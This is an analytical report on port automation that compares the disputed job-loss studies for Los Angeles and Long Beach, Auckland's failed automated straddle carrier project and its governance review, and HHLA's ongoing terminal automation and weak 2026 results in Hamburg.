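*Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns, 2022) found that automation at LBCT and TraPac eliminated 572 full-time-equivalent jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. Flaming and Burns work for the Economic Roundtable, a nonprofit research group in Los Angeles, and the ILWU's Coast Longshore Division paid for the study. Flaming said the union "didn't have any voice in the content", according to Transport Topics' *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union*.

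UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024) gives the fullest outside account of the method. Flaming and Burns measured hours of dockwork per container and the ratio of hours worked aboard ship to hours worked on land. Shipboard tasks such as unfastening the containers are hard to automate, so if hours on land fall relative to hours aboard ship, machines have probably replaced people. Flaming and Burns again compared the automated terminals with the conventional ones in the two ports, and estimated a loss of 572 to 627 jobs, or 4.4 to 4.8 percent of the roughly 13,000 people who work on these docks in a typical year.

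Transport Topics also reports the loss as 535,848 hours a year, which doesn't match the job count well. That is about 940 hours per job, less than half a full-time year, and only 2.7 percent of the 19.5 million hours that Flaming and Burns give for the two ports. Unless their definition of a full-time job is unusual, the loss in hours is considerably smaller than "about 5 percent of jobs" suggests.

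Flaming and Burns accept that the automated terminals grew. LBCT and TraPac handled 9 percent of the ports' containers in 2013 and about 18 percent after automating. Schmidt (2022), in *Why does the U.S. lag other nations so badly*, reports that they attribute this growth to cargo taken from neighbouring terminals and to larger sites. Larger sites cannot explain the higher throughput per acre, but the cargo taken from neighbours might.

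Flaming and Burns have their own agenda. They recommend a fee on new automated equipment for the workers it displaces and a tax to replace lost payroll revenue. They also claim that automation attracts shipping companies because it lets them avoid American workers and their union, but hours and container counts cannot establish a motive.

### How the baseline reverses the result

The two studies disagree less about the facts than about what to compare them with. Paid hours are the clearest example. By Nacht and Henry's figures, paid hours at the two automated terminals rose 31.5% between 2015 and 2021, while the number of containers they handled at least doubled. Whether that rise in hours is a gain or a loss depends on how many hours one would otherwise have expected.

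| What the 2021 hours are compared with | Hours expected | Actual hours (131.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The same terminals' hours in 2015 | 100 | 31.5 percent more |
| Growth at the conventional terminals (13.9 percent) | 113.9 | 15 percent more |
| 2015 labour per container, with cargo growing as fast as the two ports' total (30 percent) | 130 | about the same |
| 2015 labour per container, with the cargo they actually handled (at least double) | 200 | 34 percent fewer |

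The first two rows show the employers' result, and the last follows the union study's reasoning. The 30 percent in the third row is the growth in the ports' total container volume between 2015 and 2021. The UCLA Labor Center took this figure from the employers' association and reports it as "more than 30%". In that row's comparison, the automated terminals provided about as much work as two ordinary terminals that had kept their share of the cargo, but they needed a much larger share to do so.

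Labour per container probably fell by more than 34 percent. If the two terminals' share of the cargo doubled while the total rose by 30 percent, their cargo grew to about 2.6 times its old level, and hours per container halved. That agrees with the employers' own chart, on which an hour of labour at the automated terminals moves up to twice as much cargo. The Pacific Maritime Association still measures efficiency by cargo moved per work hour. In its 2025 annual report, it calls modern terminals about 50 percent more efficient on that basis, which means a third less labour per container.

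So both sides agree that a container takes far less work at an automated terminal, but they disagree about where the extra containers would have gone if LBCT and TraPac had not automated. If other terminals in the same harbour would have handled them, dockworkers there lost those hours, and the last row is the right comparison. If they would have gone to New York, Savannah or Vancouver, local dockworkers would never have had that work, and the employers' comparison is fairer.

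Both answers have some support. At times during the pandemic, more than 100 ships waited offshore, so the conventional terminals could hardly have taken all the extra cargo promptly. Cargo bound for the Midwest and beyond can also move through other ports. According to Martin (2024), a study published by the employers' association, the two ports' share of Asian imports fell from 55 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2023. But much of the other cargo is for Southern California's own large market and would probably have come through these ports anyway. Neither study traces the individual shipping services that moved.

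Diversion also makes the conventional terminals a poor comparison group. When a shipping line moves a service from a conventional terminal to an automated one, hours rise at the automated terminal and fall at the conventional one, so the gap between them widens without any new work. By the same rough figures, cargo at the conventional terminals grew by about 17 percent, far less than the ports' total cargo did.

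The starting year, 2015, was also not a clean baseline, because TraPac already had automated machines. It was a bad year for the whole harbour too. The Federal Maritime Commission (2016) recorded twenty ships anchored off the two ports at one point and lower container volumes at both, as shipping lines diverted cargo to Canada and Mexico. Fortune (2015) reported that the automation work was adding to the congestion. This low starting point makes later growth look larger, especially at terminals that were then under construction, and the end year, 2021, was a pandemic record.

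Nacht and Henry also report that the registered ILWU workforce in the two ports grew by 11.2 percent from 2015 to 2021, against 8.4 percent at the other West Coast ports. This comparison avoids the problem of diversion within the harbour, but it counts people rather than hours. It also leaves out the most exposed workers, the more than 10,000 "casuals" who pick up shifts when work is available and can take years to log enough hours to register with the union. Michigan Public (2022) reported that this wait could lengthen if work on the docks shrinks. Casuals could therefore lose much of their work to automation without any registered member losing a job.

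A third study, by the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation, started from the employers' concern about competition and assumed that automation would raise productivity by 10 percent. According to the UCLA Labor Center, the study's ten-year simulations still ended with 3,480 to 6,450 fewer jobs than without automation. This result also assumes that operators would automate 50 to 90 percent of the jobs at risk, far more than they have so far.

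### The UCLA interviews

California's legislature commissioned the UCLA Labor Center's work through a 2020 law on port automation. The researchers convened a panel of three union representatives, three terminal operators, the heads of the two ports and two legislative appointees. In 2023 they interviewed all ten, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and promised them anonymity.

The terminal operators were less enthusiastic than their association. One pointed to a competitor's troubled start with automated equipment and said, "I don't want to be the guinea pig". A port authority representative thought it was still unclear whether automation was about productivity at all. Several interviewees preferred longer working hours and more use of the railway tracks inside the terminals. A union representative said automation was more about control than efficiency.

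The operators' doubts carry some weight because they came from the side bargaining for the right to automate. But none of the three ran LBCT or TraPac, so the interviews include no first-hand account from the managers of either automated terminal. The researchers also designed a survey of dockworkers but dropped it because the contract talks were too sensitive. The UCLA Labor Center concluded that the case for automation was unproven and asked for more open data.

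### The right to automate in the West Coast contract

West Coast dockworkers have bargained over machines since 1960, when the union dropped its restrictions on labour-saving equipment in return for protection from layoffs and a share of the gains. The 2008 contract explicitly allowed "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals". In 2010 an arbitrator said the union had gained maintenance and repair work on the new equipment in exchange for giving employers a firmer right to automate. Eligible union members are also guaranteed up to 40 hours' pay a week if they cannot find full-time work.

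The contract the union ratified in 2023 keeps the right but narrows it. It sets minimum crews for terminals that introduce automated equipment and bars operators from automating the fitting and removal of the locking cones between containers. People who operate cranes remotely must work from the dock. Terminals must also employ "automation clerks", who watch for exceptions and resolve them. If an arbitrator finds that an operator's automation violates the union's right to certain work, the operator must stop automating until it fixes the violation.

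### What the port commissions have done

An operator with a contractual right to automate still needs its landlord, the port, to permit construction. Public harbour commissions approve the leases and construction permits, and they are not bound by the labour contract.

The conflict became public in 2019, when APM Terminals wanted to use automated straddle carriers at Pier 400 in Los Angeles. The company told regulators that it needed the electric machines to meet California's environmental rules, according to FreightWaves' *Port Report*. Union members protested at the harbour commission's meetings. That April, Nacht, Henry and the consultant John Martin argued for automation in a paper from the Pacific Maritime Association (2019), three years before Nacht and Henry published their comparison. APM's project went ahead, and by 2022 the company was testing automation on a quarter of the terminal.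 Flaming and Burns dispute the environmental argument, because a terminal can electrify its machines and keep the drivers.

Since then, the commissions have been reluctant to approve automation. Total Terminals International, the largest terminal in Long Beach, announced in 2021 that it planned to automate. Tirschwell reports that it had a crewing agreement with the union's consent by about 2023, but that the commission had approved nothing by May 2026. The Fenix terminal in Los Angeles had not filed an application. An unnamed observer told him that the ports would not agree to any redevelopment that supported automation the union opposed.

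In practice, an operator now needs the union's support to automate. According to the Journal of Commerce (2026), people at the ports cite LBCT as the precedent because it won the union's approval first, and many in the industry now regard it as the most efficient terminal in the harbour. Mongelluzzo (2026) reports that the port authorities are working jointly with operators and the union on future projects. The employers point to a contract clause that forbids union interference with labour-saving devices. Others reply that union members who speak at a public meeting are exercising free speech.

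In 2025 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 34, which would have stopped the ports from using public funds to require or encourage automated equipment, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Senate Bill 34* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it would limit modernisation and hurt competitiveness, as FreightWaves' *Union hits Newsom veto of measure to block port automation* reported. The limit on public funds mattered because the ports had paid for much of the first round of automation. Nacht and Henry describe the $1.4 billion at LBCT and $700 million at TraPac as the terminals' investments, but the UCLA Labor Center attributes the first sum to the Port of Long Beach and most of the second to the Port of Los Angeles.

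In August 2026 the Los Angeles commission approved a lease with Yusen Terminals that runs to 2056 and prepares for $200 million of zero-emission equipment, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Harbor Commission Approves 30-Year Lease with Yusen Terminals* (2026). The port is planning a new terminal, Pier 500, and will let the winning developer choose between manual and automated operation, the Journal of Commerce (2025) reported. The labour contract expires on 1 July 2028, two weeks before the Olympic Games open in Los Angeles.

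### Data that would settle the disagreement

Most of the necessary records already exist. The employers' association has the paid hours, and the ports have the container counts and acreage. A researcher independent of both sides would need monthly figures for every terminal, starting in about 2010, before either project could have affected them. The hours should include mechanics and separate casual from registered workers. The researcher would also need crane rates and ship sizes.

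A history of which shipping services moved to LBCT and TraPac, when, and from where would settle the disagreement between the two studies. If most came from neighbouring terminals, the harbour's dockworkers lost work to automation, roughly as Flaming and Burns say. If most came from other ports, or would have left without the extra capacity, Nacht and Henry are closer to the truth. Comparing total hours per container for the whole harbour with those at Oakland and Seattle-Tacoma would provide a check, since those ports work under the same contract and have no automated terminals.

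Los Angeles may soon require some of this. In March 2026, City Councilmember Tim McOsker proposed that terminal operators prepare public Workforce Impact Reports before the port approves their leases or permits. The reports would cover present and projected jobs and the effects of automation, according to his office's *McOsker Introduces Comprehensive Port Reform Package to Center Workers in Port Decisions* (2026). The company that wants the permit would write the report, so outside researchers would still need the payroll and container records to check it.

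## Auckland: an automation project abandoned after six years

Ports of Auckland, which runs the port in New Zealand's largest city, spent six years trying to automate part of its container terminal and then went back to drivers, whereas the operators in Los Angeles and Long Beach got their automated machines into regular work. Auckland Council owns the company, so the failure also became a political dispute. In 2022 the mayor asked for an independent review, and the port published it, which operators rarely do.

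### The 2016 decision

The Fergusson Container Terminal is next to the city centre and has no spare land. The company had hoped to reclaim more of the harbour but lost its consent in June 2015. *Lessons in Failure* (Haworth and Smith, 2023), a report commissioned by the International Transport Workers' Federation, gives the fullest chronology of what followed. In August 2015 the chief executive, Tony Gibson, opened a consultation on automation. "We can't go out, so we need to go up," he said.

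The company planned to buy 27 automated straddle carriers that could stack containers four high, one higher than its existing machines. It expected this to raise the terminal's capacity by about 30 percent. It also announced that capacity would rise from 900,000 TEU a year to between 1.6 and 1.7 million. A 30 percent increase would bring it only to about 1.17 million, so more than 400,000 TEU a year had to come from faster work and from a new wharf and cranes. The dockworkers' union pointed out that manned straddle carriers could also stack four high.

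The company planned to automate only part of the work. Automated straddle carriers would load lorries and move containers around the yard, while drivers would keep working beneath the quay cranes, where the company did not want to lose speed. It expected to need 50 fewer dockworkers.

The board committed to the project in April 2016 and the company announced it in August. The company signed the contract in November, according to AJOT's *Ports of Auckland outlines the timetable for completing automation*. It aimed to finish in late 2019 or early 2020.

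Most automated terminals start empty, so engineers can test them before any ship arrives. Auckland didn't have room to do this and had to automate while the port kept operating, which Gibson compared to heart surgery while playing tennis. In 2016 the company called itself the first in the world to take "this particular approach", but its 2020 annual report called it the first operating port to automate at all. The 2020 claim was wrong, because TraPac in Los Angeles and Burchardkai in Hamburg had begun earlier.

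### What had to work together

Konecranes supplied the automated straddles after taking over their original maker, Terex Port Solutions. The rest came from several suppliers that the port did not name in its public statements. The machines found their position with equipment on new masts and communicated over 24 kilometres of new fibre-optic cable. Control software directed them, and staff could take over from remote desks. All of this had to work with the port's existing operating software and with the drivers. An import container would typically have passed from a quay crane to a manned straddle, then to an automated one, and then to a lorry. At each handover, both sides needed the same location for the container.

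The software was the weak point. Roger Gray, who became chief executive after Gibson, blamed its stability and said the machines could not run at the speed the port needed. Haworth and Smith describe faults that froze the whole fleet and frequent stoppages for updates. In testing, the port never ran more than six of the straddles at once. One dockworker who worked with them recalled "unprogrammed movements". The company did not say publicly which program was at fault, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problem was in the planning software, the vehicle control or the links between them.

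### Half-automated, from 2018 to 2021

Construction of trenches, new paving and cabling reduced the terminal's capacity in 2018, before any automated machine served a ship. The company estimated the loss at about 20 percent, while Henning Harders, a logistics firm, put it at 20 to 30 percent. That November, lorry companies began adding a congestion charge of about NZ$50 per container. The port then postponed the start of automated work from 2019 to 2020 to avoid another peak season like that one.

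Automated operation began in June 2020 in the northern part of the terminal, about a third of the whole, while the rest stayed manual. The automated yard had served its first ships by September, and by March 2021 it had served 80 ships and handled about 50,000 containers. Haworth and Smith compare this with roughly 650,000 containers for the whole port and conclude that the manual yard did over 90 percent of the work. The larger number is probably in TEU, because the port counts its annual traffic that way. If the 50,000 is a count of individual containers, the automated share would be nearer 12 percent, still low for a third of the site.

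Haworth and Smith reproduce the port's own annual figures:

| Year to June | Containers (TEU) | Moves per crane per hour | State of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 973,722 | 35.6 | Construction, first tests |
| 2019 | 939,680 | 32.5 | Construction at its peak |
| 2020 | 880,781 | 30.8 | Testing; first COVID lockdown |
| 2021 | 818,238 | 24.6 | Automated yard serves ships |
| 2022 | 811,565 | not given | Further testing, then cancellation |

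The crane rate fell by 31 percent in three years. Almost half of that drop came before the automated straddles served any ship, so construction must have caused a good part of it. Slow machines cannot have caused all of the rest either, because under the plan drivers still worked beneath the cranes.

Dividing the yard probably caused much of the damage. Before the split, containers from a busy part of the terminal could overflow into another. Afterwards the automated yard was usually less than half full, while the manual yard was near or above capacity and could not use the spare space. In a crowded yard, a straddle carrier has to move more containers to reach the right one, which delays both lorries and cranes. Lorry drivers made the imbalance worse by choosing the manual side when they could, because they did not want to wait for a machine that might stop.

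The company had also let its fallback, the manual workforce, shrink. It expected to need fewer people, so it stopped replacing workers who left, and by November 2020 it was 50 to 80 short. It filled the gap with longer hours, up to 60 a week, until the union won a limit of 48.

Delays at Auckland disrupted other ports. In early 2022, ships waited up to 22 days for a berth at Auckland, and some went to Tauranga or Northport instead. Shipping lines added surcharges to Auckland cargo. The head of the freight forwarders' federation said a container could take two weeks instead of two days to travel by rail from Tauranga to Auckland. Lyttelton, on the South Island, lost calls because ships left Auckland too late to make them.

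### The accidents of November 2020 and June 2021

In early November 2020 the port took the automated straddles out of service for an urgent software fix. Later that month one of them failed to make a turn, went over a concrete barrier and crashed into a container. The port notified the workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe, and updated the software, as RNZ's *Automation flaw at Auckland port causes another setback* reported.

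In February 2021 the Maritime Union of New Zealand (2021) published a photograph of a stack that had tipped over and jammed beneath a straddle carrier's lifting frame. The union's national secretary, Craig Harrison, said the stacking program had put forty-foot containers on top of twenty-foot ones. Two short containers can normally support a long one if they line up, so the complaint was presumably about misaligned containers or a single short one underneath. If the union was right, the port had faults in the software that chose where containers went as well as in the software that drove the machines.

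The following month CHASNZ, a construction-safety trust reviewing the port at the council's request, found that the project could not make a robust safety case for the automated straddles. The company accepted that it had to complete a safety review before automating the whole terminal. It set three other conditions: an agreed level of productivity, an agreed level of software stability, and enough trained staff. Once it had met all four, it would close the terminal for 84 hours to convert the manual side. It did not set a date and warned customers that productivity would drop at first.

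At about 3 a.m. on 17 June 2021, a software fault made an automated straddle hit a stack with the container it was carrying. The port said its geofence, a virtual boundary that keeps people and automated machines apart, had protected everyone. It also said the fault could be dangerous in other circumstances and suspended automated work, according to Port Technology's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations* (2021). It then extended the manual yard, Container News' *Ports of Auckland halts automated operations due to software malfunction* reported. Gibson resigned the same month.

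The automated straddles injured nobody, and RNZ's *Auckland port's controversial automation system paused after another crash* (2021) confirms this for the June accident. Three dockworkers died at the port between 2018 and 2022, all in manual operations. According to WorkSafe's *Court Summary* of the first death, the driver's manned straddle tipped over during a U-turn, and the port's bonus scheme rewarded speed without taking safe driving into account.

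Phil Goff, the mayor, called the automated machines' behaviour "life-threatening" in *Furious Phil Goff on a future without port automation*, a Newsroom interview reposted by Cubic. The company's claim that nobody was at risk depends on the geofence working, and the safety case that would have tested this did not exist.

### Cancellation and what it cost

After the June accident, the company kept a smaller automated area for testing, expanded it in January 2022 and aimed to finish by March. A new board asked two independent experts to assess the system. Both said it needed much more time and money, but neither could say how much. The financial news site interest.co.nz reported that the board cancelled the project in June 2022 and returned the terminal to manual work.

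The port wrote off about NZ$65 million, mainly for the automation software and guidance system. The Maritime Executive's *Review Finds Missteps in Failed Auckland Terminal Automation Project* (2022) gives the loss as about US$36 million, so reports that put it at US$65 million nearly double it.

The write-off covers only what the port could no longer use. The new wharf, cranes, paving and lorry area arrived as planned and stayed in service. Larger totals of NZ$330 million and NZ$400 million are also in circulation, but the money lost was well below NZ$400 million. The company's capital spending came to NZ$382 million in the three years to June 2020. At its earlier average of NZ$41 million a year, it would have spent NZ$123 million, so the extra was about NZ$260 million, and some of that paid for the wharf and cranes. However, the write-off excludes the refitting of the straddles, lost business,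 and roughly NZ$160 million in dividends that the council might otherwise have received, although the pandemic probably accounts for some of the last two.

Haworth and Smith put the total cost at NZ$1.2 billion. This consists of the write-off, about NZ$150 million in shipping surcharges and NZ$1 billion for delayed imports. The economist Timothy Hazledine estimated the cost of the delayed imports by assuming that a delay costs NZ$1 per tonne per hour, that imports were 3.4 million tonnes a year and that the average delay was five days. Those assumptions give NZ$408 million a year, or about NZ$610 million from November 2020 to April 2022. Reaching NZ$1 billion would take an average delay of about eight days, or some cargo that the report does not mention. The estimate also attributes all of the delay to automation, even though there was a worldwide shipping crisis at the time.

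### Mark Binns's review

Auckland Council wanted to know how the former board and chief executive came to start the project, according to Scoop's *Auckland Council Seeks Review Of Ports Of Auckland Automation Project*. The port's new board appointed Mark Binns, a lawyer who chaired the state-owned Crown Infrastructure Partners and had worked on many of New Zealand's largest construction projects. He examined governance and some aspects of procurement and delivery, but did not test the software. The published report is two and a half pages long.

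Binns called the business case unsatisfactory. It did not set out or test its assumptions properly, its financial analysis was simplistic, and it had no plan for staffing or managing the change. The company had studied its capacity problem for more than a decade, but in April 2016 it did not formally compare its options again or confirm why partial automation was the best one.

Binns considered the lack of IT risk analysis the most significant gap in the business case. The board was approving a project that depended on new software, and had no proper account of what would happen if the software was late or unreliable.

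The company's process for choosing a supplier was not structured well enough. The supplier, which Binns does not name in the published extracts, had worked for the port as a consultant since 2012 and had helped set the assumptions behind the plan, so it had a commercial interest in the plan's conclusions. The contract contained no adequate guarantees of software performance, and the port carried the risk that the new system would not work with its own. According to the NZ Herald, Binns thought the company should have asked its lawyers for an opinion, and perhaps taken independent advice on integration. Nobody seems to have told the board that the guarantees were missing.

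The project team worked in isolation, with little support from the rest of the business. It had too few trusted senior experts to check the plan against how the terminal ran, and senior managers had too little say in buying the software. Some had concerns that did not reach the board. Binns also described clashes of personality and working style.

He held the board's directors responsible for the decision and for monitoring the supplier. They had reports from KPMG, the internal auditor, but not enough detail from their own managers. On balance, they had not done enough to understand the risks.

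### Acceptance tests and contract milestones

A company that buys a complex system usually agrees with the supplier on acceptance tests, which the supplier must pass before the buyer takes the system over. Contracts commonly tie payments or the start of the next stage to these tests. They let both sides check whether the software works as promised.

Somebody changed vital test criteria so that the system could pass more easily. Binns wrote that "the rationale for changing the acceptance tests could not be identified". He also found poor governance around the contract's main milestones. Bevin (2022), in *‘Incomprehensible’ failures in POAL’s ill-fated automation*, describes the contractual failings over the technology in general as "incomprehensible", a description that would cover the missing guarantees as well as the tests.

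Suppose, as an invented example, that a test requires 24 hours without a software stoppage and the parties shorten it to eight. A system that freezes every 12 hours will fail the original test but often pass the shorter one. The project then reaches a milestone and the board hears that testing is on schedule, although the software has not improved.

No reason was on record for changing the tests in Auckland, so nobody could judge afterwards whether the change was sensible. A test can reasonably be changed if it measures the wrong thing or is impossible to run in a terminal full of ships. But the port had no adequate performance guarantees and carried the integration risk, so the tests were probably its best remaining protection.

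### Gibson's and Coutts's replies

Gibson and Liz Coutts, the former chair of the board, rejected the review. Coutts called it "fundamentally flawed" in an interview with Newsroom. They maintain that the project could have succeeded and that COVID and the workforce's attitude held it back. Binns recorded that former directors thought the decision to cancel was wrong.

The COVID explanation has some force. Haworth and Smith, who are critics of the project, accept that the closed border kept out specialist technicians, but reply that other New Zealand ports went through the pandemic without Auckland's problems. Those ports were not trying to get a new system running with engineers from overseas, so the comparison suggests that automation made Auckland more vulnerable to the pandemic. COVID cannot explain the first delays, however. Before the border closed in March 2020, the port had already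 postponed the start, partly because of its own congestion. Newsroom also reports that in 2016 a resident's challenge over the height of the new cranes delayed their import.

The complaint about the workforce is harder to check. Newsroom lists "skittish operators" who intervened in the automated system among the project's problems. After a machine has gone over a barrier, an operator who stops another one early may be overcautious or doing the job well. Telling the two apart would take the logs of each intervention, which the company has not published.

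Gibson also blamed Goff for publicly undermining the port, and the council for abolishing the investment company that had stood between the council and the port. Goff called the second argument "a total cop-out". He was not neutral, since he represented the port's owner and had been criticising the port for more than a year.

The cancellation does not refute Gibson and Coutts. The two expert assessments found that finishing would take a lot more money and time, not that it was impossible. The new board decided it could not justify an open-ended bill, and a board with more patience or more money might have carried on. Binns's criticisms of the contract, the business case and the reporting would still be valid even if the software had eventually worked.

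### The unions' account

The Maritime Union of New Zealand had opposed the project from the start and told management that automated terminals were slower. Scoop's *Automation Report Confirms Total Debacle With Failed Ports Of Auckland Project* reports that, after the review, Harrison said the union had repeatedly warned about the project. The union saw automation as a continuation of a bitter 2012 dispute, when the company tried to contract out the work of its unionised dockworkers. It says the company consulted it only through two briefings on a decision already made.

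The union and the federation that paid for *Lessons in Failure* both had jobs and bargaining power at stake, but their warnings were right about the outcome, and the dockworkers saw the faulty machines up close. Still, *Lessons in Failure* goes further than its evidence in two places.

It says that Binns particularly emphasized the failure to use workers' expertise. The passages it quotes are about senior managers and "trusted senior subject experts from within the business". Those experts may include experienced dockworkers, but Binns does not say so, and he does not mention the union in these passages.

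The report also links the deaths to automation, through the pressure on drivers to make up for slow machines. This explanation could apply to the later years, when injuries requiring time off rose from about 5 per million hours worked in 2018 to 16 in 2021. It is a poor explanation for the first death. The driver died in August 2018, almost two years before automated operation began, and the bonus scheme dated from the 2012 dispute. Construction had reduced the yard's capacity by the time of the death, so the project may have added some pressure, but the court case was about the bonus scheme and the lack of supervision.

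### The port since 2022

The new board accepted Binns's recommendations. Its chair, Jan Dawson, said the former leadership had taken on the project "for the right reasons", according to RNZ's *Ports of Auckland automation project review finds poor management* (2022). In August 2022 the company set up a project management office to oversee large projects, the trade magazine DCN reported. That December the company signed a new agreement with the union, which gave dockworkers salaries and better safety measures.

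The company planned to refit the automated straddles for drivers, which would let it stack containers four high without automation, much as the union had suggested. It also began hiring eight new dockworkers a month so that it could offer ships fixed arrival times again.

The port took several years to recover. In the year to June 2025 it handled 883,516 TEU, slightly more than in 2020, and the share of ships leaving the container terminal on time rose from 49 to 72 percent, according to DredgeWire's *Port of Auckland delivers $85m profit driven by volume growth*. The next year volume grew by 5.5 percent to 932,209 TEU, and underlying profit reached a record NZ$111.2 million (Crisp 2026, *Auckland also hitting new highs*). The council received a dividend of NZ$55 million, compared with NZ$3.7 million in 2021.

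These results show that the terminal can do well with drivers, but they do not isolate the effect of using manual work instead of automation. Car imports rose by 17.7 percent and helped the profit, and the containers crossed a wharf and passed under cranes that the company had bought as part of the automation programme. Traffic is still below the 973,722 TEU of 2018, although another year of growth at the 2026 rate would take it past that. The reported results do not include a crane rate, so they do not show whether Auckland has regained its earlier 35.6 moves per hour. Its rival Tauranga averaged 30.8 in 2026, according to DCN's *Tauranga profit up 23% for new record*.

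Coutts warned in 2022 that without automation the port would run out of capacity sooner, and that imports would then have to travel from other ports at greater cost. That has not happened yet. By 2025 the company had also obtained consent for new wharf developments at Bledisloe and Fergusson North, which eased one of the constraints behind the 2016 decision. Dawson said in 2022 that other ports had automated successfully and that ruling out automation for good would be "short-sighted".

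## Hamburg: automating terminals while they keep working

Hamburger Hafen und Logistik AG (HHLA), Hamburg's largest container operator, is still carrying out the kind of conversion that Auckland abandoned. Its three container terminals handle about two-thirds of the port's containers. Altenwerder has had driverless vehicles and yard cranes since it opened in 2002. HHLA is automating Burchardkai, an older terminal, in stages while ships keep calling. Tollerort still relies on drivers. Outsiders can follow the work in HHLA's quarterly results, although these don't include crane rates.

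### What HHLA is replacing, and in what order

HHLA began automating Burchardkai in the yard, where straddle carriers used to stack the containers. It cleared parts of the old stacking area and built blocks with automated cranes on rails. Most of the 24 planned blocks were in place when HHLA began preparing two more in 2026. During this work, people still drove the straddle carriers that brought containers from the quay, so the terminal was semi-automated.

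The current stage replaces those drivers. In the first quarter of 2026, HHLA was testing a new area for automated guided vehicles at Burchardkai, according to its *Interim Statement January to March 2026*. By the end of June, the vehicles were in regular use and had reached berths 3 and 4, according to its *Half-year Financial Report January to June 2026*. HHLA had also opened a workshop to maintain them. New quay cranes for ships of 24,000 TEU are to follow at berths 1 and 2.

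Automating the yard first makes sense because a yard crane can work with almost any vehicle. A straddle carrier can set its container on the ground at the end of a block and leave, and the crane collects it when it is free. Driverless transport is harder to add because the vehicles have to work with the quay cranes and the yard cranes at once, in an area closed to pedestrians and manned machines.

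HHLA has published little about how old and new equipment share the yard at Burchardkai, but the general difficulty can be inferred from the machines. Each time HHLA adds a berth to the driverless area, the boundary between the two systems moves. The terminal operating system has to plan for driverless vehicles on one side and human drivers on the other. A container that arrives at a berth with driverless vehicles and leaves from one with straddle carriers has to be stacked in a block that both can reach or carried across the boundary. Conventional terminals routinely move a late ship to a free berth, but this helps less if the ship's containers are stacked on the other side of the boundary.

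The change may also remove a buffer. Ordinary flatbeds would have to wait for a yard crane to unload them, whereas a straddle carrier could put its container down itself. HHLA did not specify in its 2026 reports whether it bought ordinary flatbeds or lift vehicles.

A terminal built as a greenfield project becomes a brownfield one once its first machines wear out, and Altenwerder, which opened more than twenty years ago, is now being rebuilt too. HHLA is dismantling old quay cranes and replacing them with new ones that have two trolleys. The old cranes have to come down before the new ones go up, so the terminal has to manage with fewer cranes for a time. The first three new cranes started work in April 2026 and were still in what HHLA calls the stabilisation phase at mid-year. Three more were being assembled, and HHLA had ordered two further batches. HHLA is also testing the automation of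 a crane that loads trains.

### The results for 2026

The Hamburg terminals handled 4.2 million TEU from January to September 2026, 7.7 percent less than a year earlier (Strong 2026, *Hamburg terminal disruptions hit throughput*, in the trade magazine Port Strategy). Operating profit in the container segment, which also includes small terminals in Odesa, Estonia and Italy, fell by 51.3 percent to €29.4 million.

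The profit figure in Strong's article covers all nine months, though it could be mistaken for a third-quarter result because it comes straight after the description of that quarter. HHLA's *Interim Statement January to September 2025* reported a container profit of €60.4 million for the same months of 2025, and 51.3 percent less than that is €29.4 million. Subtracting the half-year figures shows that profit for the third quarter alone fell from €17.6 million to €12.2 million, or about 31 percent.

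The same subtraction gives the other quarters:

| 2026 | Hamburg throughput (million TEU) | Change on 2025 | Container segment profit (€ million) | Profit a year earlier | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 1.37 | −6.6% | 12.8 | 18.0 | Ice and snow; driverless vehicles in tests |
| April–June | 1.41 | −8.0% | 4.4 | 24.8 | Driverless vehicles in regular use; new cranes at Altenwerder |
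| July–September | 1.41 | −8.3% | 12.2 | 17.6 | Strikes; further automation |

The second quarter, after the winter and before the strikes reported in August and September, was by far the worst for profit. The year-on-year comparison was also hardest for that quarter, because the second quarter of 2025 was very good.

Hamburg had a strong year in 2025, with throughput up by 6 percent over the first nine months. The 4.2 million TEU of 2026 is only about 2 percent below the 4.29 million of 2024, but the container segment's profit has dropped by 42 percent over the same two years, from €51 million in nine months of 2024.

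HHLA cut its 2026 forecast twice. In March it expected throughput to rise significantly and the group's operating profit to reach €175–195 million. On 20 July it lowered this to a slight fall in throughput and a profit of €150–170 million, and in October to a significant fall and €115–135 million, according to Strong (2026), in *HHLA cuts full-year earnings forecast*. About €12 million of the October cut was a write-down in the logistics business, unrelated to the terminals. HHLA had also lowered its expectations in October 2025, partly because of the automation work, according to Port Technology's *HHLA revenue and EBIT rise in first nine months of 2025* (2025).

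HHLA's chief executive, Jeroen Eijsink, said in November that the company had made good progress with its plans but was not yet where it wanted to be operationally. He said it was focusing on "stabilising automated processes" and on handling ships and cargo better. 4investors' *HHLA* (2026) carries the same statement in German, under a headline that attributes the fall in profit to write-downs, strikes and problems at the container terminals.

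### Ice, rail works and shifts in trade

The explanations changed during the year. HHLA mainly blamed the harsh winter for the first quarter, reporting restrictions that at times badly affected its Hamburg terminals and rail transport (HHLA, 2026). But it also reported that the situation had largely stabilised before the end of March, and throughput then fell further behind 2025 in each of the next two quarters. The winter probably explains a good part of the poor start but very little of the later shortfall.

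In July HHLA put the automation work and construction on the rail network first among its explanations, saying both had disrupted operations more than it expected. Rail construction can disrupt a terminal even if every crane is running, because containers that cannot leave by train stay in the yard. Containers did stay longer in 2026, and the extra storage fees kept the container segment's revenue level in the first half while throughput fell. But a fuller yard is slower to work in, so those fees partly reflect the disruption.

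HHLA also lists war in the Middle East, which raised fuel prices and disrupted shipping routes, and a drop in traffic with China and North America. Some of that traffic moved because shipping lines had regrouped their alliances. Alliance members share space on one another's ships, and a new alliance may call at different ports.

Press reports gave these causes different weight. In August, Tageblatt's *Hafenkonzern HHLA rutscht in die roten Zahlen* (2026) opened its report on the half-year loss with winter, rail works and geopolitical crises. ntv's *Hamburger Hafen hofft nach schlechtem Start auf Erholung* (2026) listed ice floes, snow and automation, and asked why Hamburg was losing traffic despite a global upturn. The global comparison is a little unfair to Hamburg, since container traffic grew by 2 percent worldwide in the second quarter but fell by 1.6 percent in north-west Europe, according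 to estimates by the consultancy Drewry that HHLA cites.

### What the strikes were about

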